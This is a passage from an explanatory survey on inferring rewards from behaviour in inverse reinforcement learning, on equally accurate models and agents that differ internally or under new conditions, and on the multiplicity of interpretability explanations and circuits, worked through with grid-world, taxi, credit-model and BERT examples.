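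For people, one option may also be neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as another. Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but to many people it doesn't seem so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains how philosophers use such cases to argue that none of the three relations holds between some options. Others reply that one of them does hold but we don't know which, or that "better" is too vague to settle the matter.

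Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by choices alone. On their account, a person is indifferent between $x$ and $y$ only if every third option compares in the same way with both. If some third option beats one but not the other, the person is indecisive. In their example, Mrs. Watson has to select one item for two children to share. One child ranks $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$, while the other ranks $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$. Both prefer $y$ to $z$, so she always takes $y$ over $z$. They disagree about $x$ and $y$, and about $x$ and $z$, so in those cases she tosses a coin. If she were indifferent between $x$ and $y$, she would always take $x$ over $z$, just as she takes $y$ over $z$.

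The blog post *A Madness to Her Method* (2010) objects that such a person is irrational. Someone could offer to swap her $y$ for $x$ and then her $x$ for $z$, and if both coin tosses led her to accept, she would end up with $z$, which both children like less than $y$. This is a fair criticism of Mrs. Watson if she tosses a coin at every offer without considering what she has given up, but it is a weak criticism of the test, which only has to detect indecision.

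Poor discrimination produces the same pattern, which is a more serious difficulty for the test. Ok and Tserenjigmid discuss an old model in which a person notices a difference in value only if it exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, and the tunnel is worth 2, the bridge 2.03 and an improved tunnel 2.06. The person notices that the improved tunnel is better than the old one, but notices no difference between the bridge and either tunnel. By Eliaz and Ok's definition this person is indecisive between the bridge and the old tunnel, even though a single number describes the value of every option.

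Indecision in Raz's sense cannot arise for the agents in the earlier examples. A Q-learning program compares numbers, and two numbers are either equal or not. If a small improvement to one option doesn't seem to affect the program's choice, the likely explanations are that the gap between the options was larger than the improvement, that the program's estimates are imprecise, or that it failed to register the change.

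### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this kind of inference from single choices to whole policies. It starts with a policy, or a record of behaviour, and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention uses ranging from understanding animal behaviour to teaching a machine by demonstration when nobody can write down a suitable reward.

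Every method that infers an agent's reward from its behaviour needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the reward leads to the behaviour. The simplest is that the agent follows an optimal policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced the formal problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), observed that under this assumption a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Every Q-value is then zero, so all actions tie and every policy is optimal. An observer who watches an agent walk across the four-by-four grid to the far corner therefore can't rule out that it has no goal and breaks ties in a way that happens to lead there.

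A reward of zero everywhere can't explain the agent's behaviour if the observer knows that the agent uses *every* optimal action. With a reward of zero, such an agent would sometimes walk into walls or turn back. If it varies between right and down in the nine tied cells but never makes any other move there, its reward can't be zero everywhere.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly how much different kinds of behaviour reveal about the reward, given unlimited data and a known environment. The paper calls an optimal policy "maximally supportive" if the policy takes every optimal action with positive probability. Such a policy reveals exactly as much about the reward as the full set of optimal policies, because either one is enough to list the best actions in every state, and that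 list is all the information the set contains.

### Rewards with the same optimal policies

The list of best actions leaves a great deal open. To construct another reward with the same list, first assign any number $\Psi(s)$ to each state as its new value. (The value of a state where the task ends stays at 0.) Then set the new reward $R_2$, which may depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on $s$ and $a$, so that

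$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was one of the best actions under the old reward. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ means the average over possible next states. The best actions all reach the new value and every other action falls short of it, so the same actions are still best. Skalse and colleagues prove that this procedure produces every reward with the same optimal policies, and no others.

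A suboptimal action's shortfall can be any positive number. Walking into a wall in the grid wastes one step, but the same 512 policies would be optimal if the loss were a thousand times smaller or larger. Optimal behaviour doesn't determine the order of the suboptimal actions either. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0 under one reward and 10, 0 and 9 under another. The first action is best under both rewards, but if it becomes unavailable, the second is best under one reward and the third under the other. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment except those with just one state and two actions, rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently.

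One family of these changes, called potential shaping, preserves more than the list of best actions. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and pays the agent for moving to states with a higher potential:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential of a terminal state, where the task ends, is 0. Over a whole trip, the additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on entering a state $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ on leaving it one step later, which discounting reduces to $\gamma\Phi(s')$. Every Q-value in state $s$ therefore falls by $\Phi(s)$, so the ranking of the actions and the gaps between them do not change.

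In the grid, which has no discounting, we can use the original value of each cell as its potential. The start has a potential of −6 and the cell to its right has −5, so the new reward for stepping right is $-1 + (-5) - (-6) = 0$. The same calculation gives 0 for every step toward the goal, −2 for every step away from it and −1 for walking into a wall. The new reward describes an agent that doesn't mind how long it walks but dislikes losing ground, yet in this grid it behaves identically to the original agent, which wants a short trip.

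### Why mistakes are informative

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one that never does. Many methods assume that an agent is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that it takes better actions more often but occasionally takes worse ones:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. In the starting corner of the original grid, right and down are worth −6, while up and left hit a wall and are worth −7. With $\beta = 1$, the agent moves right or down with probability 36.6% each and walks into each wall with probability 13.4%. An observer who knows $\beta$ can take the logarithm of the ratio between these two figures, which is 1, and so recover the action's exact shortfall. (If $\beta$ is unknown, a gap of 0.5 with $\beta = 2$ would fit just as well.)

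Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. They prove the same for agents that earn a bonus for keeping their actions random.

S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose that driving through the tunnel delivers the parcel on time nine times in ten and late one time in ten. A reward of 2 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 1 for arriving on time and 11 for arriving late, since $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 11 = 2$. The second reward is higher for arriving late, but a courier that can't influence the traffic behaves the same under both. Rewards for impossible events can also vary freely, because those events have zero probability.

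In the grid, a reward that depends only on the cell and the move consists of 60 numbers, one for each Q-value. Each move has only one result, so there is nothing to redistribute between results.

| What the observer knows, for every cell | Independent equations it gives for the 60 rewards |
|---|---|
| One optimal action, with an unknown tie-breaking rule | 0 |
| All the optimal actions | 9 |
| The probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent, with known $\beta$ | 45 |
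| The optimal Q-values | 60 |

Knowing a single optimal action gives only inequalities, since it must be at least as good as the others. Knowing all the best actions adds one equation for each of the nine ties. The four probabilities in each cell fix three differences in value, which gives 45 equations for the 15 cells and leaves 15 numbers undetermined, the potentials. The optimal Q-values determine the whole reward, because rearranging the Bellman equation gives $R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$ when $s'$ is the only possible next state. Together with a map, the courier's Q-values therefore determine the reward for each road, even though they don't determine which road it will take.

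### How a deterministic agent hides its ties

Most trained agents that pick the highest-valued action do so deterministically, so an observer sees only one action in each state, even when several are optimal. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent follows an optimal policy but doesn't use every optimal action, its behaviour can fail to reveal even which policies are optimal.

This is true even if the observer knows how the agent breaks ties. Suppose the agent always goes right when right and down are equally good. In the original grid, it goes right until it reaches the last column and then goes down. If every downward move outside the last column instead had a reward of −1.5, this would be the only optimal policy. The agent would therefore behave the same in every cell under both rewards, although the original reward has 512 optimal policies.

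The difference matters to anyone who trains a second agent on the inferred reward. If downward moves cost 1.5 but the observer infers that all moves cost 1, the second agent may well go down first. Its trip then costs 7.5 when it could have cost 6.

Records of real trips reveal even less, because they omit the states that the agent doesn't visit. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states are almost unconstrained, except that the moves leading to them must not look attractive. For example, if the agent always follows the top edge, nine of the grid's cells never appear in the record. One of them might contain a prize of 100, as long as the moves leading to it carry a large enough penalty to cancel out the prize.

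### Using the reward somewhere else

Researchers infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour partly because a goal should still make sense when circumstances change. A courier that wants to deliver parcels quickly should take another road when the bridge closes. But a reward that explains behaviour perfectly in one environment may be useless in another.

The first of the two rewards for the grid gives −1 for every move. The second gives 0 for progress, −2 for losing ground and −1 for hitting a wall. An observer could store the second reward as a table of cells and commands, in which the command "right" in the starting corner earns 0. If the controls were then reversed, so that each command moved the agent in the opposite direction, the best plan under the first reward would still be to reach the goal in six moves. Under the second, the agent could repeat "right" in the starting corner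 for ever, hitting the left-hand wall and earning 0 each time, whereas any command that took it out of the corner would earn −1. In the original grid, "right" never led back to the starting corner, so behaviour in that grid could not have shown what the agent would earn if it did.

The transfer theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this point. Suppose we choose any number for each state-action pair whose outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments. There is a single reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly and whose average for each of those pairs in the new environment is the number we chose. The theorem applies to optimal policies, Boltzmann-rational policies and even Q-values, because S′-redistribution leaves all of them unchanged.

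Suppose, for example, the courier's behaviour reveals that driving through the tunnel is worth 2 on average when 10% of trips are late. Suppose also that in another city, half of trips are late.

| Reward if on time | Reward if late | Average when 10% are late | Average when 50% are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | −7 | 2 | −2 |

All three rewards explain the courier's behaviour in the first city equally well. If the bridge is still worth 2 in the second city, the two roads are equally good under one reward, the tunnel is better under another, and the bridge is better under the third. A reward of $2.5 - 0.25L$ for arriving on time and $2.25L - 2.5$ for arriving late gives the tunnel an average of $L$ in the second city.

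Skalse and Abate go further and prove that even a very small change in the environment allows the largest possible disagreement on their measure of the distance between rewards. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so it may matter less in practice, when an observer has outside knowledge about which rewards are reasonable. If the share of late trips only rises from 10% to 11%, the average reward can rise from 2 in the first city to 6 in the second only if the reward is −38 for arriving on time and 362 for arriving late. An observer who knows that every delivery is worth between −10 and 10 can rule that out and conclude that the second city's average is within 0.2 of the first's.

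Skalse and colleagues also note that their result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Transfer can still be unsafe when the reward can't vary this way, as in the example with the reversed controls, where both rewards depend only on the cell and the command.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Potential shaping cancels out only if the agent discounts at the rate used in the shaping formula, so for a more patient agent, the shaped reward can make different actions optimal than the original reward does. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, since a candidate reward must be consistent with the agent's behaviour in all of them.

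### Inferring goals and rationality together

All of these theorems assume that the observer has the right behavioural model. If the model is wrong, even a tie can mislead the observer. Suppose the observer believes that the grid agent is Boltzmann-rational, but it actually follows the rule "right before down". In a thousand visits to the starting corner, it never goes down. The Boltzmann model fits this record better the larger the gap in value between the two moves, so the best estimate of the gap is infinite, although the true gap is 0. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the model improved.

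It is tempting to let the data decide, by inferring the reward and the behavioural model at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this does not work without further assumptions. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. Many different pairs produce the same policy. For an agent that crosses the grid along the top edge, these include:

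| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Makes the total reward as large as possible | −1 for every move |
| Makes the total reward as small as possible | +1 for every move |
| Follows a fixed list of moves and ignores the reward | 0 for every move |
| Makes the total reward as large as possible | 0 for each move on the list, −1 for any other |

The agent in the first row wants to arrive quickly and is good at it. The agent in the second row wants to walk for as long as possible and is as bad at it as possible. The agent in the third row wants nothing, and the one in the last row wants to do exactly what it does. All four behave identically in every cell, so observing more of their behaviour here cannot tell them apart.

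Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity, the usual way to choose between theories that fit the same data, doesn't help here, even though most people would say that the first explanation is simpler. Suppose the shortest computer program that describes the true planner and reward is 1,000 bits long. Running that planner on that reward produces the policy, so a program for the policy need only be slightly longer than 1,000 bits. "Follow this policy and ignore the reward" adds one short instruction. The empty explanation in the third row is therefore never much more complicated than the true one, whatever the true one is, and may be simpler. Similar arguments cover the second and fourth rows.

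The result shows that a preference for simple explanations can't be relied on to find the true one, though it may sometimes do so. The observer needs some knowledge of the planner or the reward from another source. The courier's developers can get this easily by reading the line of code that picks the highest-valued action, which rules out a planner that minimises its reward. People who study animals or other people have no such code to read. Even a correct account of the planner is not enough if the agent has false beliefs about its surroundings, since it may then choose badly while pursuing a sensible goal.

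### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues reply to some of these worries by pointing out that finding the one true reward is often unnecessary. If every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application, it doesn't matter which one a method returns. For example, a company that wants a second courier to drive as well as the first can use any reward with the right optimal policies.

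This reply is correct provided that the behavioural model is right, the company uses the reward in the same environment and with the same discount factor, and the data determine at least which actions are optimal. Data from Boltzmann-rational agents meet this last condition, and so do data from agents that use every optimal action, at least in the states they visit. Data from a deterministic agent may not, as the example with the costly downward moves showed.

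Practical training often stops short of the optimum, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies as well as the identity of the best. A Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour reveals this ranking, but optimal behaviour generally doesn't, because it never shows how bad the worse options are. A learner that settles for the second-best action might lose almost nothing under one reward consistent with the optimal agent's behaviour and a great deal under another.

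The reply is much weaker when the purpose is to explain. Skalse and Abate note that an inferred reward must match what the demonstrator wanted if it is used to understand an agent's motives, but not if it is used for imitation. "It wants a short trip" and "it dislikes losing ground" make the same moves optimal in every cell of the grid, so an engineer could safely build a new agent from either. But they explain the agent's step to the right differently, and its behaviour in that grid gives no evidence for one over the other.

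## Do agents that behave identically also work identically inside?

The two grid programs always make the same moves, but anyone reading their code could see that one looks up stored arrows and the other compares distances. A trained neural network has no readable code, only a large collection of numbers. Gross and colleagues studied a hundred networks that drive a simulated taxi. They first determined which networks behaved identically, then measured which inputs each network was most sensitive to.

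### A hundred copies of one driver

The taxi must take passengers to their destinations without running out of fuel. It can move in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off. The network receives ten numbers: the coordinates of the taxi, the passenger and the destination, the fuel level, whether the passenger is on board, how many jobs are finished, and a flag called "done". The first job is always the same, and later ones are random.

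Gross and colleagues used Storm, a program that analyses random systems exactly, to compute one policy that is certain to complete five jobs. They recorded its action in every state and trained 100 networks, each from a different random seed, to imitate it. This method, called behavioural cloning, uses no reward. The task may well have many optimal policies, but Storm's policy specified one action in each state, even where others were equally good, so all the networks learned from the same choices.

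Gross and colleagues used a tool called COOL-MC to check whether two policies behave identically. Test drives could not prove this, because the jobs are random and a difference might show up only on the next run. Starting from the initial state, COOL-MC looks up the network's action, adds every state that could follow to a map, along with its probability, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. If two policies produce the same map, nobody can tell them apart by watching them do this task.

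The 100 networks' policies fall into ten classes. The largest contains 82 policies, all of which always complete five jobs. The other 18 fail at least some of the time, and some never finish five jobs. The comparison covers only states that the taxi can reach from its usual start, so the 82 policies may act differently elsewhere.

### How different were the 82 policies?

Gross and colleagues looked for internal differences using saliency, which measures how much a small change in each input would change the network's output. They combined the results over all states in the training data and ranked the ten inputs for each policy. Their paper lists the rankings of the 21 policies that share a ranking with at least one other. These 21 policies have nine distinct rankings, which implies that the remaining 61 policies each had a unique ranking.

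Seventy different rankings among 82 policies sounds like a lot of variety, but the printed ones are quite similar. All 21 policies have the same five inputs at the top, in one of four orders:

| Policies | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | done | taxi's x | fuel | taxi's y | on board |
| 3 | done | fuel | taxi's x | taxi's y | on board |
| 2 | done | fuel | taxi's y | taxi's x | on board |
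| 2 | done | taxi's y | fuel | taxi's x | on board |

Ranks also don't show how much the scores differ. If two inputs have almost the same score, a tiny change swaps their order.

The "done" flag ranks first in saliency, which is a reason to be cautious about the measure. The flag presumably marks the end of the task. If so, it has the same value whenever the taxi has a decision to make, so it can't help the taxi decide. It can still have a high saliency, because saliency measures the effect of a hypothetical change.

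Saliency also depends only on the network's output for each input, so two networks that computed exactly the same outputs with different algorithms would have identical saliency. The different rankings therefore show that the taxis' action scores respond differently to the inputs, even though the same action always scores highest. Someone watching the taxi can't see this difference, but it isn't evidence of a different algorithm.

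### What happened on longer shifts

Gross and colleagues then gave more jobs to five policies that were identical on the five-job task. The table shows the probability of completing all the jobs.

| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
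| Policy 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permissive policy, best case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At seven jobs, one policy always succeeds and two always fail. Nothing in their behaviour on five jobs could have warned anyone of this.

Gross and colleagues conclude that the internal differences show up when conditions change, which goes a little beyond the evidence. On a longer shift, the taxi is still driving after five finished jobs. That situation was missing from the training data, and nothing in training determined what the networks should do there. Gross and colleagues don't test whether a policy's feature ranking predicts how it will fail, and they leave the link between rankings and particular changes to future work.

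In the majority vote, the taxi takes whichever action most of the five policies choose. This does much better than a randomly chosen policy at seven jobs. At eight, the vote always fails because most of the policies are wrong, while policy 2 alone would succeed 23% of the time.

The permissive policy allows any action that at least one of the five policies would take, and Storm then searches for the best way to choose among the allowed actions. The result of 1 in every column means that a successful policy exists within the set. But at ten jobs the permissive policy also allows choices that always fail, because all five original policies fail every time and use only allowed actions. A safety guarantee would need the worst case, which a model checker can also compute.

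The permissive policy made Storm's search much smaller. The full model of the task has 72,064 states and 335,544 transitions, while the restricted one has 6,209 states and 12,149 transitions. This could help when a full model doesn't fit into memory, although the search still needs an accurate description of how the taxi's world works.

These results come from one small simulated environment. Because the agents were trained by imitation, the results are also limited evidence about reinforcement learning, in which each agent gathers its own experience and may settle on a different optimal policy. Identical behaviour might be much rarer there than 82 in 100. Gross and colleagues suggest obtaining identical pairs in that setting by removing parts of a trained network while preserving its behaviour.

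Under their narrow definition, a Rashomon set can't contain two policies with the same feature ranking. Two of the same researchers used the usual, broader definition, with a tolerance of 5%, in *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025). Under a definition like that, all 82 taxi policies would qualify, and so would optimal policies that take different routes.

### Equally accurate models, contradictory explanations

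Researchers had already found similar disagreement among models that make predictions about people. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, used three datasets on credit and insurance risk. They explained each prediction with Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. The sign of a value shows whether a feature raised (positive) or lowered (negative) the person's predicted risk. For each dataset, they compared 100 networks that differed only in their random seed and, separately, the best 36 of 1,224 models with various designs and settings.

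| Chance that two models disagree about one person | Only the seed differs | Different designs and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Top three features, or their directions, differ | 35.6–72.1% | 59.9–83.5% |
| At least one top-five feature changes direction | 0.6–20.1% | 19.5–62.7% |

An applicant might hear that their existing lines of credit counted against them, when an equally good model would have counted the same lines in their favour.

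Brunet and colleagues found that when models agreed on a prediction, such as a person's score, this was not a reliable sign that their explanations agreed. A Shapley value compares predictions for artificial applicants, who have some of the real person's features and some taken from elsewhere, so two models that agree about the real person can still disagree about the artificial ones.

Some disagreement comes from the explanation method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that popular estimators use random samples, so the attributions can change between runs even for the same model and prediction. Brunet and colleagues ruled this out by using the same samples for every model.

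A larger study, Thackshanaramana (2026), *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, covered only cases in which five models made the same prediction. Four of the models were built from decision trees and one was linear. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the models' feature rankings disagreed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5. For one income dataset, the main features were marital status, relationship and occupation in the tree-based model XGBoost, and education, sex and age in the linear model.

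Thackshanaramana attributes disagreement between models to their type rather than to chance in training. The paper reports that two XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, whereas XGBoost and the linear model disagreed substantially in 61.9% of cases. The perfect agreement is weak evidence because XGBoost makes no random choices with the default settings the study used, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. Chance in training clearly matters for agents built from neural networks, since pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially 34.4% of the time, compared with 10.0% for pairs of tree-based models and 6.7% for pairs of linear ones.

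Thackshanaramana also argues that more data won't remove the gap between trees and linear models if the effect of one feature depends on another, because a linear model can't represent that. This is compatible with the convergence that Poiret and colleagues observed, since agreement can improve with more data but level off before it is complete.

Someone with many equally accurate models can cheat by picking the one whose explanation suits them, which is known as x-hacking. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared H2O and AutoGluon, two packages that train many models automatically, on 28 datasets. The near-best models from H2O agreed less about which features were important than those from AutoGluon. Part of that gap may arise because Woźnica and colleagues measured importance differently for H2O's deep-learning models.

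One proposal for reducing such disagreement is to base explanations only on how a model treats realistic inputs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) defends this principle by arguing that models with the same decision mechanism should get the same explanation. The principle would deal with the artificial credit applicants, but it could backfire for the taxis. Their policies behaved differently in states that the original task never reached, so an explanation that left out those states could not have revealed the problem.

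### Looking at the parts of a network

Saliency and Shapley values relate a network's outputs to its inputs, while mechanistic interpretability studies the parts in between. Researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that can reproduce some behaviour, and for the algorithm it carries out. One might expect each network to have only one correct explanation of this kind.

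Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that expectation on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each of these circuits had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for 45,543 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched perfectly, with 159 possible placements in total.

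The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause, and that testing networks on a single trivial task may exaggerate the problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a much simpler example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If we switch off $B$, the output still equals $X$, so $A$ alone is a perfect circuit, as is $B$ alone, and as are both together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$.

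Changing one part at a time in the full system resolves it:

| Test | Full system | Circuit $A$ | Circuit $B$ | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X=1$, force $A$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $X=0$, force $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts gives the right output in both tests. In this case the explanation seemed ambiguous because the original test was too weak, and both of the smallest circuits were incomplete.

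### Many circuits in language models

The same ambiguity occurs in real language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The correct next word is "Mary". By penalising overlap during the search, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off. The circuits shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of all the connections in either. They also found a circuit of just three connections, and could still find another good circuit when they excluded any one of those connections from the search.

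These circuits are sufficient for the task, but GPT-2 may not normally use them. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit and kept everything else, the network chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet the remaining network still contained all but 96 connections of the other circuit, which scores 100% by itself. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when other parts of the network are inactive.

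Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, changed the activity of selected neurons and left the rest of the network running. The test questions required an intermediate answer. For example, to reach the answer "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*, one must first identify the main character, "Simba". For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and gave them the activity they had when the model was asked only for the intermediate answer. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some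 of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

Different circuits may be parts of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked different, even when the researchers repeated the search with equally common words. But circuits found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks to follow two rules that used different parts, and their tests detected the difference. This makes it less likely that they had missed a difference in mechanism among the 75 circuits.

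That result doesn't answer the question for every set of circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits are versions of one mechanism.

Some networks also behave almost identically while using algorithms known to be different, and measurements of their internal activity can reveal the difference. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two find duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate, and scored the similarity of the networks' internal activity from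 0 to 1. Networks that sorted had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, but only 0.01 to those that counted.

### When do two explanations conflict?

Some philosophers are less troubled by having many explanations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that biologists explain life in terms of ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without having to decide which level is correct. They argue that a neural network likewise needn't have a single correct division into parts, and that researchers should choose a division that suits their purpose.

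The choice of level affects what researchers find. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of large components stay much the same from one example of a task to the next, but overlap heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to the task but vary between examples. Researchers may therefore need to study single neurons to learn what is special about a task, and large components to get a stable description of it.

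This reply works for explanations at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the level fixed. They count two explanations as conflicting if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or where it is located in the network. By this standard, for a single grid program, "it compares distances" is compatible with "it finds a shortest path" but conflicts with "it looks up a stored arrow".

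The exact claim in each explanation also matters. In the example with two copies, "$A$ is enough to produce the output" and "$B$ is enough to produce the output" are both true. "The output depends only on $A$" and "the output depends only on $B$" conflict, and both are false. Many of the circuits found in language models support only the first kind of claim.

Explanations of two models can differ, and each may be right about its own model. One taxi network can be more sensitive to fuel and another to position, just as two credit models can treat the same line of credit in opposite ways. The explanations conflict when someone turns them into claims about the world, for example by telling an applicant that the line of credit makes them a greater risk.

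Méloux and colleagues mention the more pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network's behaviour. For the five-job task, a description of any one of the 82 taxi policies would perfectly predict the behaviour of all the others. But on a seven-job shift, the same description could predict certain success for a taxi that is certain to fail.

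## How differently do equally good models behave in new conditions?

The taxi experiment can't show how often equally good models behave differently in new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues had already looked for such differences in 2020, in models built for practical use, including some that detect eye disease and others that interpret text.

### Why a held-out test can't choose between models

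D'Amour and colleagues argue that if a pipeline checks only held-out performance, its choice among equally good models is arbitrary. Some of those models might work well after release, but nothing in the pipeline selects for them.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers: the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and less than 5% in the second. When they fitted such a model to early data, its forecast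 depended on the starting value of $D$.

Training data that favour the wrong feature cause a different kind of failure. One model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict cancer in the training data, so the most accurate model had to use it. In the epidemic example, by contrast, the correct forecast fits the early data as well as any other, so the data give no reason to prefer it.

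Retraining can distinguish the two kinds of failure, because only underspecification should make the retrained versions differ. D'Amour and colleagues trained each model several times, usually changing only the random seed, and checked that the versions did about equally well on held-out data. They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour the held-out test doesn't cover.

### Eye scans and job titles

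One of their models detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They made ten versions from the same pretrained network, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). They then stress-tested the versions on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

The ten versions differed more in accuracy on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Chance could explain some of this, because the new camera supplied only 287 photographs and the ordinary test had 3,712. But D'Amour and colleagues allowed for the sample sizes and found that a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007). They also compared how well two versions' stated probabilities matched the true frequency of disease, and found almost no difference on the four familiar cameras but a clear one on the new camera.

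The evidence from their ten models of skin conditions was weaker. Chance could explain the variation in accuracy for three of the four skin types tested, and the fourth gave p = 0.03. Four independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in nine. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

The differences were much larger for BERT, an early language model. The researchers pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, for a total of 100 models per task. The stress test measured how much a model relied on gender stereotypes. They checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They repeated this for many occupations and correlated the results with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

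| Task | Range on the ordinary test | Range of correlation with real gender shares |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how similar two sentences are | 0.87–0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.3–0.7 |
| Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 96.0–96.5% correct | 0.26–0.51 |

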